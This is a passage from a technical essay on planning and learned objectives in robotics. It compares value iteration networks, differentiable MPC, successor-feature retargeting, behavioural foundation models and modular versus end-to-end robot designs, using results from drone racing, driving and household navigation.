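After round 1, the squares to the robot's left and right have the same value, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them. In round 2, the bottom right square rises to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 because it is next to the doorstep, while the person's square reaches only −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, so the robot goes right. Each round spreads information by one square, so larger maps need more rounds.

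Tamar and colleagues noticed that an image-processing network can perform these steps. A convolution computes a weighted sum over a small window at each position in an image. With one window for each action, the convolution can pick out the square that the action leads to, multiply its value by γ and add the reward. A second operation keeps the largest result at each square. K rounds of planning are therefore K identical layers, and ordinary training can pass the error from a wrong move back through them to the reward map. If an expert went right where the network went up, training might lower the reward on the person's square.

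"Value Iteration Networks" trained networks with built-in planning layers to copy shortest paths on random maps, then tested them on new maps. On maps of 28 by 28 squares, the planning network reached the goal 97% of the time, against 74% and 77% for two networks without planning layers. On 8 by 8 maps the gap was only about two points. In a harder test, the network had to find its way around steep ground on Mars using overhead photographs, without any measurements of height. It succeeded 84.8% of the time. A conventional planner with a separately trained detector of steep ground succeeded 90.3% of the time, but the detector was trained on labelled examples that the planning network did not have.

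Value iteration networks had more difficulty with larger problems. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) calls the plain version impractical for planning over long distances and uses a hierarchy of planners instead. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that agents using these networks often get stuck and stop moving.

### Training through a solver

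Cars and drones have continuous speeds and angles, which fit poorly on a grid. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) showed how to train through model predictive control instead. A network outputs the coefficients of a quadratic cost, such as a target speed and the penalty for missing it, and a solver finds the controls with the lowest cost. *TurboMPC* (2026) divides the work into a forward pass, which finds the solution, and a backward pass, which calculates how that solution would change with the coefficients. The backward pass differentiates the KKT conditions, a set of equations that the best solution satisfies, so it does not need to retrace the solver's steps.

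Suppose a robot chooses its speed u by minimising

½q(u − 2)² + ½u²

The first term penalises speeds other than 2 metres per second, and the second penalises effort. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, at u = 2q/(q + 1), so q = 1 gives a speed of 1. At that point, the speed rises by 2/(q + 1)² = 0.5 per unit of q. If the right speed is 1.2, training raises q to 1.5.

Hard limits can block this signal. If the robot may not exceed 0.8 metres per second, the solver returns 0.8 whether q is 1 or 1.1, so its output gives no information about which way to move q during training. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU* (Zhang, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) replaces each hard limit with a penalty that rises steeply near it, so the solution always changes a little when the coefficients change.

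### Racing drones with a learned cost

Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, used reinforcement learning to train a planner of this kind to fly a small drone through gates. The written reward is 10 points for passing a gate and −10 for a crash, plus a small amount for progress towards the next gate, minus a penalty for fast rotation. The planner's solver needs a smooth cost, so it cannot use this reward, which jumps at gates and crashes. Instead, a network turns the drone's velocity, its orientation and the positions of the next two gates into the coefficients of a quadratic cost. The solver contains the equations of the drone's motion and the limits of its motors, and it plans two steps ahead.

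A second network, the critic, learns the value function during training and is not used in flight. The planner is therefore trained to maximize the written reward, but in flight it minimizes the learned cost.

Romero and colleagues compared the planner with a plain network trained in the same way and with a conventional MPC that followed a precomputed fastest path. On a difficult track designed by a professional drone pilot, the planner's real laps took 5.40 seconds and the plain network's took 5.39. In simulation the planner was 0.04 to 0.06 seconds slower than the plain network, or about 1%. It reached 21 metres per second in real flight. It completed 87.5% of its real runs, and the plain network completed 85.7%. Those rates would fit seven flights out of eight and six out of seven, which are too few to show that either is more reliable.

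The planner's advantage appeared in conditions outside its training. In one simulated test, the drone started from anywhere in a cube three metres wide, after training in a cube one metre wide. In another, a gust pushed the drone with a force of 1.5 times its weight.

| Share of simulated flights completed | Learned planner | Plain network | Conventional MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal track, wider starting area | 90% | 75% | 65% |
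| Vertical track, wider starting area | 64% | 54% | 72% |
| Vertical track, strong gust | 83% | 7% | 0% |

The conventional MPC scored best in the middle row because it flew at less than half the others' speed. Romero and colleagues also changed the simulated drone's mass by up to 27%, its resistance to rotation by up to 80% and its turning limits by up to 40%, without retraining. The learned planner kept a higher success rate than the plain network under these changes. They attribute this to the equations of motion inside the solver.

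Training the planner took 11 hours 30 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for the agent without one, and each decision took 13.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.5. The drone had to make each decision within 20 milliseconds. Planning five steps ahead took 37.5 milliseconds, so with this software the drone could plan only two steps ahead.

Faster solvers have since cut the training time. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated racing car's planner on 3.3 million steps in seven minutes, 46 times faster than with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Romero and colleagues used. PPO reuses the same experience several times and must solve the planning problem again each time. The faster method uses each solved plan for a single update, but it needs a simulator through which it can trace the effect of each action. The researchers then tested the planner in a full-size Lexus on a closed course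 with a puddle at a corner. It completed all four trials, while a planner without the training spun out in all four. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a plain network, so the trials show that training the planner helped, but not whether using a planner did.

### Learned costs in cars

Self-driving researchers have used learned costs for years. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) trained one cost function to choose a manoeuvre and plan the exact path. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, trained a network to assign a cost to each position the car could occupy over the next few seconds. The planner then sampled possible paths and chose the one with the lowest cost.

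The planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) scores only paths that the car could physically drive. It samples 512, gives each a penalty between 0 and 100, and blends those with lower penalties within each group of similar manoeuvres. Training requires a human driver's path to have a lower penalty than the alternatives, by a wider margin if an alternative collides or leaves the road.

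On a standard set of recorded drives, 0.07% of the planner's plans collided, compared with 0.71% for an older cost-based planner and 0.08% for a network of similar size that outputs paths directly. On German roads that none of the systems had trained on, the collision rates were 0.68% for the cost-based planner and 2.73% for the same direct network. A direct model with 10 billion weights had a rate of 0.87% but took 1.9 seconds per frame, compared with 0.1 seconds. These tests compare plans with recordings, in which other drivers cannot react, so they are weaker evidence than actual driving.

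Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, started from a finished driving policy. They replaced its last layer with a differentiable MPC that keeps the car between the road edges and away from other cars, then trained the new system to copy the original in simulation. The copying added at most 30% to the training time of their larger policy. The combined rate of collisions and road departures fell from 5.9% to 4.6% on scenes from a dataset neither system had trained on. It stayed level on one familiar set of maps and fell slightly on another. A version with a learned cost but no limits for roads and cars stayed at 5.9%, so the gain came from the limits.

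### What the learned numbers come to mean

Joint training optimizes the reward module only for the resulting behaviour, so the module can learn to compensate for consistent mistakes in other parts of the system.

Suppose the delivery robot's world model predicts 50 seconds near people on the shopping street and 10 in the back lanes, a quarter of the real times. With the intended penalty of 0.02 per second, the street scores 11 and the lanes 9.8, so the robot wrongly takes the street. Training can fix this by correcting the world model or by raising the penalty to 0.08. Either change gives the correct scores of 8 for the street and 9.2 for the lanes, so the robot takes the lanes.

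An engineer who later sees the penalty of 0.08 would think the robot is four times as cautious as its designers intended. If she resets the penalty to 0.02, the robot returns to the crowd. If she leaves it and a colleague fixes the world model, the robot becomes too cautious. For example, a quieter street with 12 deliveries and 100 seconds near people is worth 10 points at the intended penalty, more than the lanes' 9.2. The repaired robot would score the street at 4 and the lanes at 6.8, so it would avoid the street.

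Tamar and colleagues found that the learned reward in their network corrected for an error in its planner. The planning layers apply the same moves everywhere, so they calculate as if the robot could enter a wall. The network still planned successful routes because training had given obstacles strongly negative rewards. Those rewards look like a penalty for collisions, but they also compensate for the planner's missing rule that walls block movement.

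*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) measures how much performance drops when a reward learned through one planner is used by another. The researchers inferred a reward from the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator and gave it to a perfect planner. The perfect planner earned 98% of the maximum when the reward had been learned through an exact planning procedure. It earned about 87% when the reward had been learned through a value iteration network, because that reward had adapted to the network's approximations.

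Errors can also cancel by luck between parts that were not trained together. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaced a learned world model with exact predictions and kept the planner's cost function the same. Success fell slightly in one environment. At one distance, the planner failed 16 tasks with exact predictions but had solved 11 of them with the learned model. Joint training would reinforce such cancellations because they improve behaviour.

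Romero and colleagues' drone planner adds no separate value estimate at the end of its two-step plan, so its learned cost should contain the critic's value function. To test this, they trained a drone to hover, collected about 524,000 samples, and checked whether a single linear layer could predict the cost's coefficients from the slope and curvature of the critic's value function. Curvature describes how sharply the expected reward falls away from a good state. The layer predicted the coefficients with high accuracy, but failed on random data.

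The experiments covered only hovering, with a quadratic reward, so the match may be less close in a race. Even so, the "cost" in this planner is largely a forecast of future reward. In a delivery robot built this way, the coefficient for distance from people would combine the written penalty with the expected reward from later deliveries, and an engineer could not change one without changing the other.

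Some designers train the cost directly as well as through behaviour. Abouelazm and colleagues did so with their safety margins, and their module gave a dangerous plan a higher cost than a safe one in 86% of comparisons on familiar roads and 63% on the German roads. Guessing would give 50%. The planner still had the lowest collision rate on the German roads, so its good driving was poor evidence that its costs were a reliable measure of danger.

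A learned cost can also be unreliable on states that arise only during planning. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, a cost fitted to real camera frames had 74% higher error on the states that one world model imagined. Training the cost on both real and imagined states cut the difference to 11%, but it fitted the cost to that model's mistakes, so a new world model might require a new cost.

### Editing a learned cost

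Engineers can override a learned cost more safely than they can rebalance it. Abouelazm and colleagues let an outside signal, such as a traffic light that broadcasts its colour, raise the cost of any path to the maximum of 100. This works whatever the learned cost meant, because the override replaces it. In their one illustrated scene, the direct network proposed only paths that ran the red light, and the edited planner found paths that obeyed it. They give no success rate over many scenes. Lowering the delivery robot's penalty from 0.02 to 0.005 is harder because it works only if the penalty still measures time near people.

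Hartmann and Naghizadeh design their planner to preserve part of that meaning. The planner incurs a fixed penalty per metre for crossing a road edge. A network sets the other weights and could make them so large that the penalty hardly mattered, so they force those weights to add up to 1. The network can still weight some moments of the plan more than others, but this scales the penalty and the other weights together. The road edges come from a map rather than from training, so an engineer who moves an edge knows what she has changed.

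## Changing the objective without retraining

A company with delivery robots in one city can train its policy once, with a fixed penalty for getting close to people. A company in two hundred cities will want a higher penalty near schools and a lower one in business parks, and its customers will keep changing their minds. Training a policy for every combination is expensive. If engineers can retarget the system, meaning give it a new objective without retraining, the same system can serve every city and customer. This is probably the strongest commercial case for a separate objective, because it appeals even to buyers who have no interest in reading the robot's objective.

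### Valuing a policy under new weights

Retargeting is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are quantities such as parcels delivered and minutes near people. The value of a policy is then:

value = w₁ × (expected total of feature 1) + w₂ × (expected total of feature 2) + …

The expected totals are the policy's successor features. They depend on how the robot moves but not on the weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) explains that they can therefore be used to calculate the policy's value under any weights.

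Suppose that over a shift, policy A delivers 10 parcels and spends 40 minutes near people, while policy B delivers 7 and spends 5 minutes. With a penalty of 0.05 per minute near people (the earlier 0.02 was per second), A is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and B is worth 7 − 0.25 = 6.75. With a penalty of 0.2 per minute, A is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and B is worth 7 − 1 = 6. B becomes the better policy once the penalty exceeds 3/35, or about 0.086, and the engineers can work this out without running the robot again.

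The robot can also switch policies during the shift. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a theorem called generalised policy improvement, which says that an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under any policy in its library does at least as well as every policy in the library, provided the value estimates are right. Suppose A's totals are (6, 10) in the morning and (4, 30) in the afternoon, and B's are (4, 3) and (3, 2). With a penalty of 0.05, A is better in the morning, by 5.5 to 3.85, and B is better in the afternoon, by 2.9 to 2.5. Switching from A to B at noon earns 8.4, more than either policy earns alone.

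The theorem guarantees only that the robot will do at least as well as the best policy in its library, and a policy trained for the new weights could still be better. Some objectives also aren't weighted sums of the features, such as a limit of ten minutes near people per shift, or a penalty for blocking wheelchair ramps if nobody recorded ramps. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantees extend to rewards that the features cannot express exactly.

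### Learning the features as well

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines a zero-shot agent as one that can solve any task in its environment immediately, after a training phase with no rewards. In its experiments, agents built on successor features were held back by the choice of basic features. Agents using forward-backward representations, which learn the features and their expected future totals together, did best. With good recorded data, these agents reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on the reward.

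The method starts from the successor measure M, which gives the expected number of future visits to every possible situation, with later visits counting less. Multiplying each situation's visits by its reward and adding up gives the policy's value under any reward at all. A full table of these visits would be far too large, so training compresses it into two networks:

M(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

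Here ρ(s′) is how common situation s′ is in the recorded data. F and B each output a list of numbers. The task label z is also a list of numbers, typically with a few hundred entries. For each z, training produces a policy that picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

To set a new task, an engineer writes a reward and scores a sample of recorded situations with it. She then calculates

z = average of r(s) × B(s)

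and gives z to the policy. The robot needs no further training and no search, and each decision takes one pass through a network.

The robot uses the written reward only once, when the engineer sets the task, and the policy follows z from then on. The reward is therefore not a run-time objective in the full sense. The engineer can read the penalty she wrote, but she cannot identify it in the entries of z or see directly whether the calculation preserved it.

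### Humanoids that accept new rewards

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a simulated human body with 69 control signals. Its model, Meta Motivo, also learned to keep its movements close to those in about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. The paper tests Meta Motivo on 45 rewards for behaviours such as jumping and moving forward, and compares it with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method trained from scratch for each reward.

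| Controller | Average return | Work needed for a new reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, retrained each time | 249.7 | 30 million simulated steps of training |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million weights | 151.7 | About 10 seconds |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million weights | 179.9 | The same calculation with a larger network |
| Planner with a perfect simulator | 178.5 | No preparation, but at least 30 minutes per episode |
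| Diffuser, a planner with a learned model | 85.3 | No preparation, but about 5 hours per episode |

The smaller model reached 61% of the retrained TD3 agents' performance and the larger one 72%. The comparison slightly favors TD3, because its figure is the best of five training runs. An episode lasts ten simulated seconds, so the planner with the perfect simulator ran at least 180 times slower than real time, yet it scored no higher than the larger Meta Motivo.

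Return may also overstate what the retrained agents gained. Fifty human raters judged from clips that the smaller Meta Motivo model and TD3 succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. The rewards didn't specify much about how a body should move, and the model learned the rest from the recordings. The recordings also limited the model, which struggled with tasks very different from them, such as movements on the ground.

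In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot followed rewards for walking speed, arm height and crouching, and adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. In simulation, the deployable model scored 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information and fixed physics. That comparison does not show how far either version is from an agent trained for one task.

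The calculation of z uses a random sample of recorded situations, so repeating it with the same reward can give a different policy. For one of the two rewards that Li and colleagues examined closely, a few of the resulting policies performed very badly. Those failures would worry a delivery company more than the average result, so an engineer who retargets a robot this way has to test the new behaviour before sending the robot out.

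### Why a new reward gets distorted

Calculating z means finding the least-squares approximation of the new reward using the learned features. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that this can remove the part of the reward that mattered. If none of the features relates to wheelchair ramps, the best fit to a penalty for blocking them is zero everywhere, and the robot will ignore the new rule. The recorded data may also contain too few situations that earn points.

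An approximation of the reward can have a small average error and still miss rare rewards. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recorded situations are doorsteps worth 1 point and the rest are worth nothing. An approximation that assigns zero to everything has an average squared error of only 0.01, but a robot that follows it never delivers a parcel. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts z after the fit, widening the gap between the approximated rewards of good and bad situations while keeping z close to the least-squares answer.

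This correction improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks and took 1.4 seconds per new reward. On a set of navigation and object-handling tasks, it raised the success rate of one zero-shot model from 31.1% to 39.1%, close to the 37.7% of an agent trained directly to reach goals. But the correction depends mainly on which situations rank above others. The delivery robot's choice between the street and the lanes depends on the size of a penalty, and the correction preserves that size only to the extent that z stays close to the original fit.

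Sikchi and colleagues instead let the agent practise, searching for a better z while keeping the networks fixed. Performance improved by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes, so the models already contained better policies than the calculation had found. Tu and colleagues tested the same two search methods on their navigation and object-handling tasks with 20 episodes each, and both did worse than plain least squares. The methods were rivals to Tu and colleagues' own, which could have biased the comparison, but the gains evidently depend on the task.

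### Weights as an input, and mixtures of reward models

A driving policy can take named penalty weights as an input. During training, engineers randomly vary the weights for closeness, hard braking and slow progress, and give the policy the current weights along with its view of the road. An operator can later change the driving style by changing a weight, and each decision takes no more computation than before. The weights are easier to interpret than z, but their effect depends on what the policy learned in training. If a penalty seldom changed the best action in training, the policy may have learned to ignore its weight. Using a weight outside the training range, or adding a penalty the engineers left out, requires more training.

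For a language model, the company can combine reward models while the model writes by using exp(β₁r₁ + β₂r₂) as the multiplier in the tilted distribution. In the late-parcel example, suppose a second reward model gives the two shorter replies 1 point and the full reply 0. With both weights at 1, the probabilities of the bare apology, the reason and the full reply change from 28%, 38% and 34% under the first reward alone to 36%, 48% and 16%. If the company lowers β₂ for business customers, the change takes effect with the next reply.

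Mixing objectives works less well as more are added, because fewer of the model's answers satisfy all of them. If 5% of answers satisfy one requirement, a sample of 16 has a 56% chance of including at least one that does. If another requirement is also satisfied by 5% of answers, independently of the first, only one answer in 400 satisfies both, and the chance falls to 4%. A model trained on the mixture could learn to satisfy both routinely. Separately trained reward models also don't score on a common scale, so giving them equal weights doesn't make their objectives equally important.

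### When planning transfers better than imitation

A planner handles new rewards most directly, because it recomputes its choice from the reward each time. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares planning with imitation across many tasks that share the same physics and differ only in their rewards. Each learner gets K practice episodes. The planner explores and learns the physics, while the imitator sees an expert's actions.

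With a finite number of situations, the planner's loss on every task shrinks roughly as 1/√K, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there is some set of tasks on which its average loss is at least about

H × S × C / K

up to a maximum of H, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of situations and C the number of tasks. Every movement the planner observes teaches it physics that applies to all tasks, but an expert demonstration of one task may reveal nothing about another.

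However, ten times as many episodes can cut the imitator's bound by a factor of ten, while the planner needs a hundred times as many for the same improvement. The planner therefore has an advantage only when C is larger than about H⁴ × S × A / ε, where A is the number of actions and ε the acceptable loss. Even for a toy problem with 10 steps, 100 situations, 5 actions and an acceptable loss of 1 point, that is 5 million tasks, ignoring constants. The formula compares a guarantee for the planner with a worst case for the imitator, so it is a poor guide to when the planner actually overtakes the imitator. The imitator may do much better than its worst case if the tasks resemble each other.

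The planner must also judge success on tasks it has never seen. If it has to learn a separate reward for each task, it needs new training every time, as the imitator does. A written score lets it judge a new task without learning a reward. Zhang, Huang and Du's World Action Planner uses Gemini 3.0 Flash, a model that interprets images and text. Gemini proposes a movement, and a world model generates a video of the likely result. Gemini then corrects obvious mistakes, such as hitting the rim of a basket, and ranks a few nearby alternatives.

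### Telling the robot in words

The simplest alternative to these methods is an end-to-end model that takes its goal as a sentence. Zhang, Huang and Du compared their planner with one such model, Physical Intelligence's general-purpose robot model π0.5, and with a version of their planner that executed Gemini's proposals without first predicting the results.

| Success rate | π0.5 | Planner without imagination | World Action Planner |
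|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in sequence | 9.6% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Familiar tasks, objects moved | 1.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| New tasks in simulation | 10.0% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks on a real arm | 0.0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

π0.5 often finished the first of two tasks and then stopped, because no demonstration had shown the movement between them. When the researchers moved an object, it kept reaching for the old position. It could accept any sentence, but it could carry out only what its training had prepared it for. The tests deliberately lay outside that training, and the real-arm result rests on 40 attempts, so the table does not show that the planner is better at familiar work. It is also slow, because generating the videos takes a long time.

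Like π0.5, World Action Planner takes its goal in words, but it passes them to a separate judge that scores imagined outcomes, whereas π0.5 feeds them straight into the policy. This lets the planner reach outcomes that no demonstration covered, but a person still cannot read the judge's criteria for success.

Instructions in words can express more than weights on designed features can. Anyone can ask a robot to keep wheelchair ramps clear, even if no engineer made a feature for ramps. But instructions are much less precise. "Give people a bit more space" could mean a penalty of 0.06 or 0.2, and policy B overtakes policy A at a penalty between the two. Following an instruction takes no extra computation beyond reading it, so instructions are hard to beat when the request resembles the training data. Language models have been trained on nearly every kind of instruction, so the case for mixing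 reward models is probably weaker than the case for robot planners, except when a company needs a precise and repeatable trade-off.

### Who writes the new objective

Retargeting an agent for customers assumes that customers can write objectives. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed people without AI expertise videos of simple robot tasks and asked them to specify the behaviour, either as goals (facts that should be true at the end) or as rewards (points for actions). In the main study, 15 people got 47% of their rewards right and 18% of their goals. Many listed facts that were true only along the way, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it had put down by the end.

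Two follow-up studies, with 5 and 15 people, nearly removed the difference in accuracy between goals and rewards. Clearer videos raised the share of correct goals to 73% and of correct rewards to 67%, and in a simpler version of one task both reached 67%. People preferred goals throughout, and in the main study they took an average of 82 seconds to specify goals and 149 to specify rewards. The samples were small. The tasks also involved only six or seven facts, so a real delivery service would probably be harder to specify.

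Even in the easier versions, about a third of the rewards were wrong, and a retargetable robot would act on a wrong one immediately. But another group, which saw a finished reward and three videos, picked the matching behaviour 91% of the time. A company could therefore simulate the behaviour that a customer's new objective produces and ask the customer to approve it before the objective takes effect.

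### When retargeting pays

A run-time objective saves money when

decisions per objective × extra cost per decision < cost of retraining

If retraining the delivery policy costs $2,000 and planning adds $0.00005 to each decision, the costs are equal after 40 million decisions. At the earlier rate of 180,000 decisions a day, one robot takes 222 days to reach that number, and a fleet of a thousand with the same penalty takes about five hours. If each robot has its own customer and penalty, each needs its own retraining, so the break-even time is 222 days whatever the fleet's size. A customer who changes the penalty monthly would pay $270 a month for planning or $2,000 for each retraining. The cheaper option depends on the number of decisions made under each objective, so personalisation favours planners over trained policies.

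The rule leaves out performance. Meta Motivo adds almost no compute per decision, so it would always be the better choice on compute alone, but the larger model gets 28% less return than the retrained agents. If that meant losing $28 a day for a robot that otherwise earned $100, retraining would pay for itself after about 71 days on one objective. The extra cost per decision should therefore include the value lost through worse decisions. Testing costs should be counted for both options, because a retargeted robot also behaves in a new way. A policy that takes weights or instructions as an input can avoid both the extra compute and the retraining, so planners are most useful for requests outside what such a policy learned.

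## Robots with designed interfaces against robots trained end to end

A planner can penalise closeness to people only if another part of the robot supplies their positions. Engineers call the format of this output an interface, or an intermediate representation. Common examples are a map, a list of nearby objects and a planned path. A readable run-time objective needs some interface, because people can understand a score only if it refers to quantities they recognise.

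An interface limits what later modules receive. This can reduce performance by withholding useful information, or improve it by withholding details that would cause errors. The results of two careful experiments, one with racing drones and one with household robots, seem to conflict on which effect is larger.

### Racing drones

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of flying a drone through seven gates as fast as possible. In trajectory tracking, a computer spends hours working out the fastest possible flight, including when the drone should reach each point, and model predictive control (MPC) then follows that timetable as closely as it can. Contouring control uses a simpler path with no timetable and balances progress along the path against staying close to it. The third controller was a small network trained by reinforcement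 learning in simulation, with no path to follow.

Engineers prepared all three with the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model, in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone.

| Lap time and share of successful runs | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
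| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method in the simple simulator, but the real drone crashed immediately after launch. The fastest possible flight uses all the motors' power all the time, which leaves none to correct deviations.

The path-following methods can fly reliably at somewhat lower speeds. In earlier work on the same track, trajectory tracking completed every run when engineers limited the thrust, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control had a lap time of 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it for reliability. These times are about 14% and 8% longer than the trained network's.

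Song and colleagues then looked for the cause. They trained a network on the cost that trajectory tracking uses, which measures how far the drone is from its timetable. The network followed the timetable less accurately than MPC did, and both failed in the realistic simulator. Reinforcement learning was therefore not the better optimiser. When they replaced the cost with a reward for progress through the gates, the network passed every gate in the realistic simulator. The reward at each step was

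reward = previous distance to the next gate − current distance − 0.01 × rotation speed

with 10 points for finishing and −10 for a collision. A drone that moves from 6.0 to 5.8 metres from the gate while rotating at 5 radians per second earns 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 points.

The two objectives differ most when something goes wrong. If a gust delays the drone, the tracking cost penalizes its distance from where it should have been by now, so it may cut a corner and hit a gate. The progress reward doesn't specify where the drone should be at each moment, so the drone can take whatever route to the gate is best from its new position.

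People also designed the progress reward, which is used in training as a substitute for lap time because lap time gives too little feedback to learn from. The experiment is therefore evidence for one explicit objective over another. The handicap was the planned trajectory between the goal and the motors. It was probably not planning in flight, since Romero and colleagues' learned-cost planner had no such trajectory and came within about 1% of a plain network's lap times.

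Planners usually have the advantage that engineers can change their objective without retraining, but that advantage is also small here. Song and colleagues needed ten minutes on an ordinary workstation to train the network that beat three professional pilots. An engineer who wanted a larger penalty for collisions could retrain the policy about as quickly.

Motion-capture cameras around the arena measured the drone's position, the network received the positions of the next two gates, and a conventional controller carried out the network's commands. The system was therefore not end-to-end from camera to motor, and the results show nothing about whether a network should also learn to process camera images.

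Learned control has since done well in cars driven at the limit of grip. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) trained a policy to race a simulated car by drifting, then trained it further to regain control after a skid. From 294 starting states, it recovered nearly three times as often as a standard path-following controller, and it also beat a nonlinear MPC. On a real car at one-tenth scale, the policy beat the path-following controller from all three starting states they tried. Like Song and colleagues, they assumed the car's position and motion were known.

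### Finding objects in unfamiliar homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested three systems on a wheeled robot that had to find objects such as a couch or a toilet in six homes it had never entered. Each system made 60 searches.

The modular system recognised objects with a network trained on real photographs and marked them on a map divided into 5-centimetre squares. A second network, trained in simulation, chose where on the map to look next, and a conventional planner worked out the route. The classical system was the same except that it always went to the nearest unexplored area, regardless of the target object. The end-to-end system used one network to choose the next movement from camera images, depth readings and the name of the object. That network had learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in simulation.

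| Success rate | Simulation | Six real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The two end-to-end figures, 77% in simulation and 23% in real homes, come from different versions of the network. Gervet and colleagues built four versions and tried each ten times in one real home. The version that scored 77% in simulation never found its object there. They then tested the best performer in that home, which had succeeded three times out of ten, in all six homes. Its success rate fell from 48% in simulation to 23% in real homes. That drop is smaller than the one from 77% to 23%, but the modular system still succeeded nearly four times as often in real homes as the end-to-end one.

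The map helped because a couch looks much the same on a map of a simulated home as on a map of a real one, whereas simulated images differ from real ones. A recogniser trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This mismatch affects an end-to-end robot at every step. Replacing its object recogniser with the modular system's helped in the real home, but the network still used the raw images.

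The map also made failures easier to explain. Five of the modular system's six failures came from the depth sensor, such as when reflections in mirrors and televisions added nonexistent objects to the map or left out real obstacles. Engineers could respond by buying a better sensor. When the end-to-end robot kept returning to the same corner of a kitchen, engineers had no map or plan to inspect.

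Gervet and colleagues tested a single end-to-end design, which had trained only on simulated images. They left for future work a design that receives labelled outlines of objects instead of raw images. The modular system beat the classical one by only six searches out of 60, so most of its advantage over the end-to-end robot came from the map and planner it shared with the classical system.

### Why the results are compatible

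The winner in each experiment had a learned part that trained in simulation on inputs that are almost the same in reality. The drone's network received gate positions, and the household robot's exploration network received a map. The losing methods depended on the drone's exact response to its motors or on the appearance of rooms, both of which changed between training and use. An interface therefore seems to help when its information stays valid outside the simulator. A map of a home stays valid, but a timetable for a drone is valid only if the drone behaves like the model.

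The delivery robot's penalty for closeness to people requires a report of where people are, but not a timetable. Engineers could keep a map of pedestrians, as in the homes, while letting the robot choose its movements freely, as in the drone race, and the penalty would still be readable. A readable objective requires only some of a traditional robot's interfaces, and the one that slowed the drones is not among them.

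The length of the task may also matter. *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (Chaplot, 2021) uses end-to-end reinforcement learning for short-range navigation and modular systems with explicit maps for long-range navigation, where a robot has to remember what it has already explored.

### Robot arms, with language models as the planners

Since these experiments, end-to-end robots have improved through vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks such as π0.5 that follow written instructions. Developers pretrain them on large datasets and then fine-tune them on demonstrations of the task.

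In modular robots, a general-purpose language model can now replace much of the hand-written planning. The designed interface is a set of functions, such as "locate the pot", "move the gripper here" and "close the gripper", which the model either calls one at a time or calls from a program it writes.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews dozens of comparisons between the two approaches, including two on real arms. In the first, a system called Show-Harness used Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose small movements, which a fixed program turned into bounded motions. It succeeded in 89% of 100 attempts to place objects in containers, while a π0.5 model fine-tuned on 164 demonstrations succeeded in 39%. In the second, a system called AMP1 had Claude Opus 5.5 write code to control an arm on twelve tasks. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, compared with 49 for the better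 of two learned policies and 30 for π0.5. Unlike the learned policies, AMP1 could recover from robot errors, but it still succeeded in 94 trials without that ability.

The first test provided about 16 demonstrations per task, which is very few. More would help, though perhaps not enough. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), seven learned policies trained on 50 demonstrations, and the best, again π0.5, succeeded in 47.6% of its attempts on real arms. None of the seven ever clipped a cable into place. The comparison is also less even than the number of demonstrations suggests, because the language models in the modular systems had learned from an enormous amount of other data.

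In simulated tests, VLAs with enough data for a task did about as well as programs written by a coding agent, but their success rate fell much more when conditions changed. On the LIBERO benchmark, the best of nine policies fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task succeeded 98.8% of the time. The coding agent, which had practised in the simulator without any demonstrations, wrote programs that succeeded 98.5% of the time. When the researchers moved the objects to new positions, the programs still reached 76.0%, while the best of the policies with reported results reached 42.3%.

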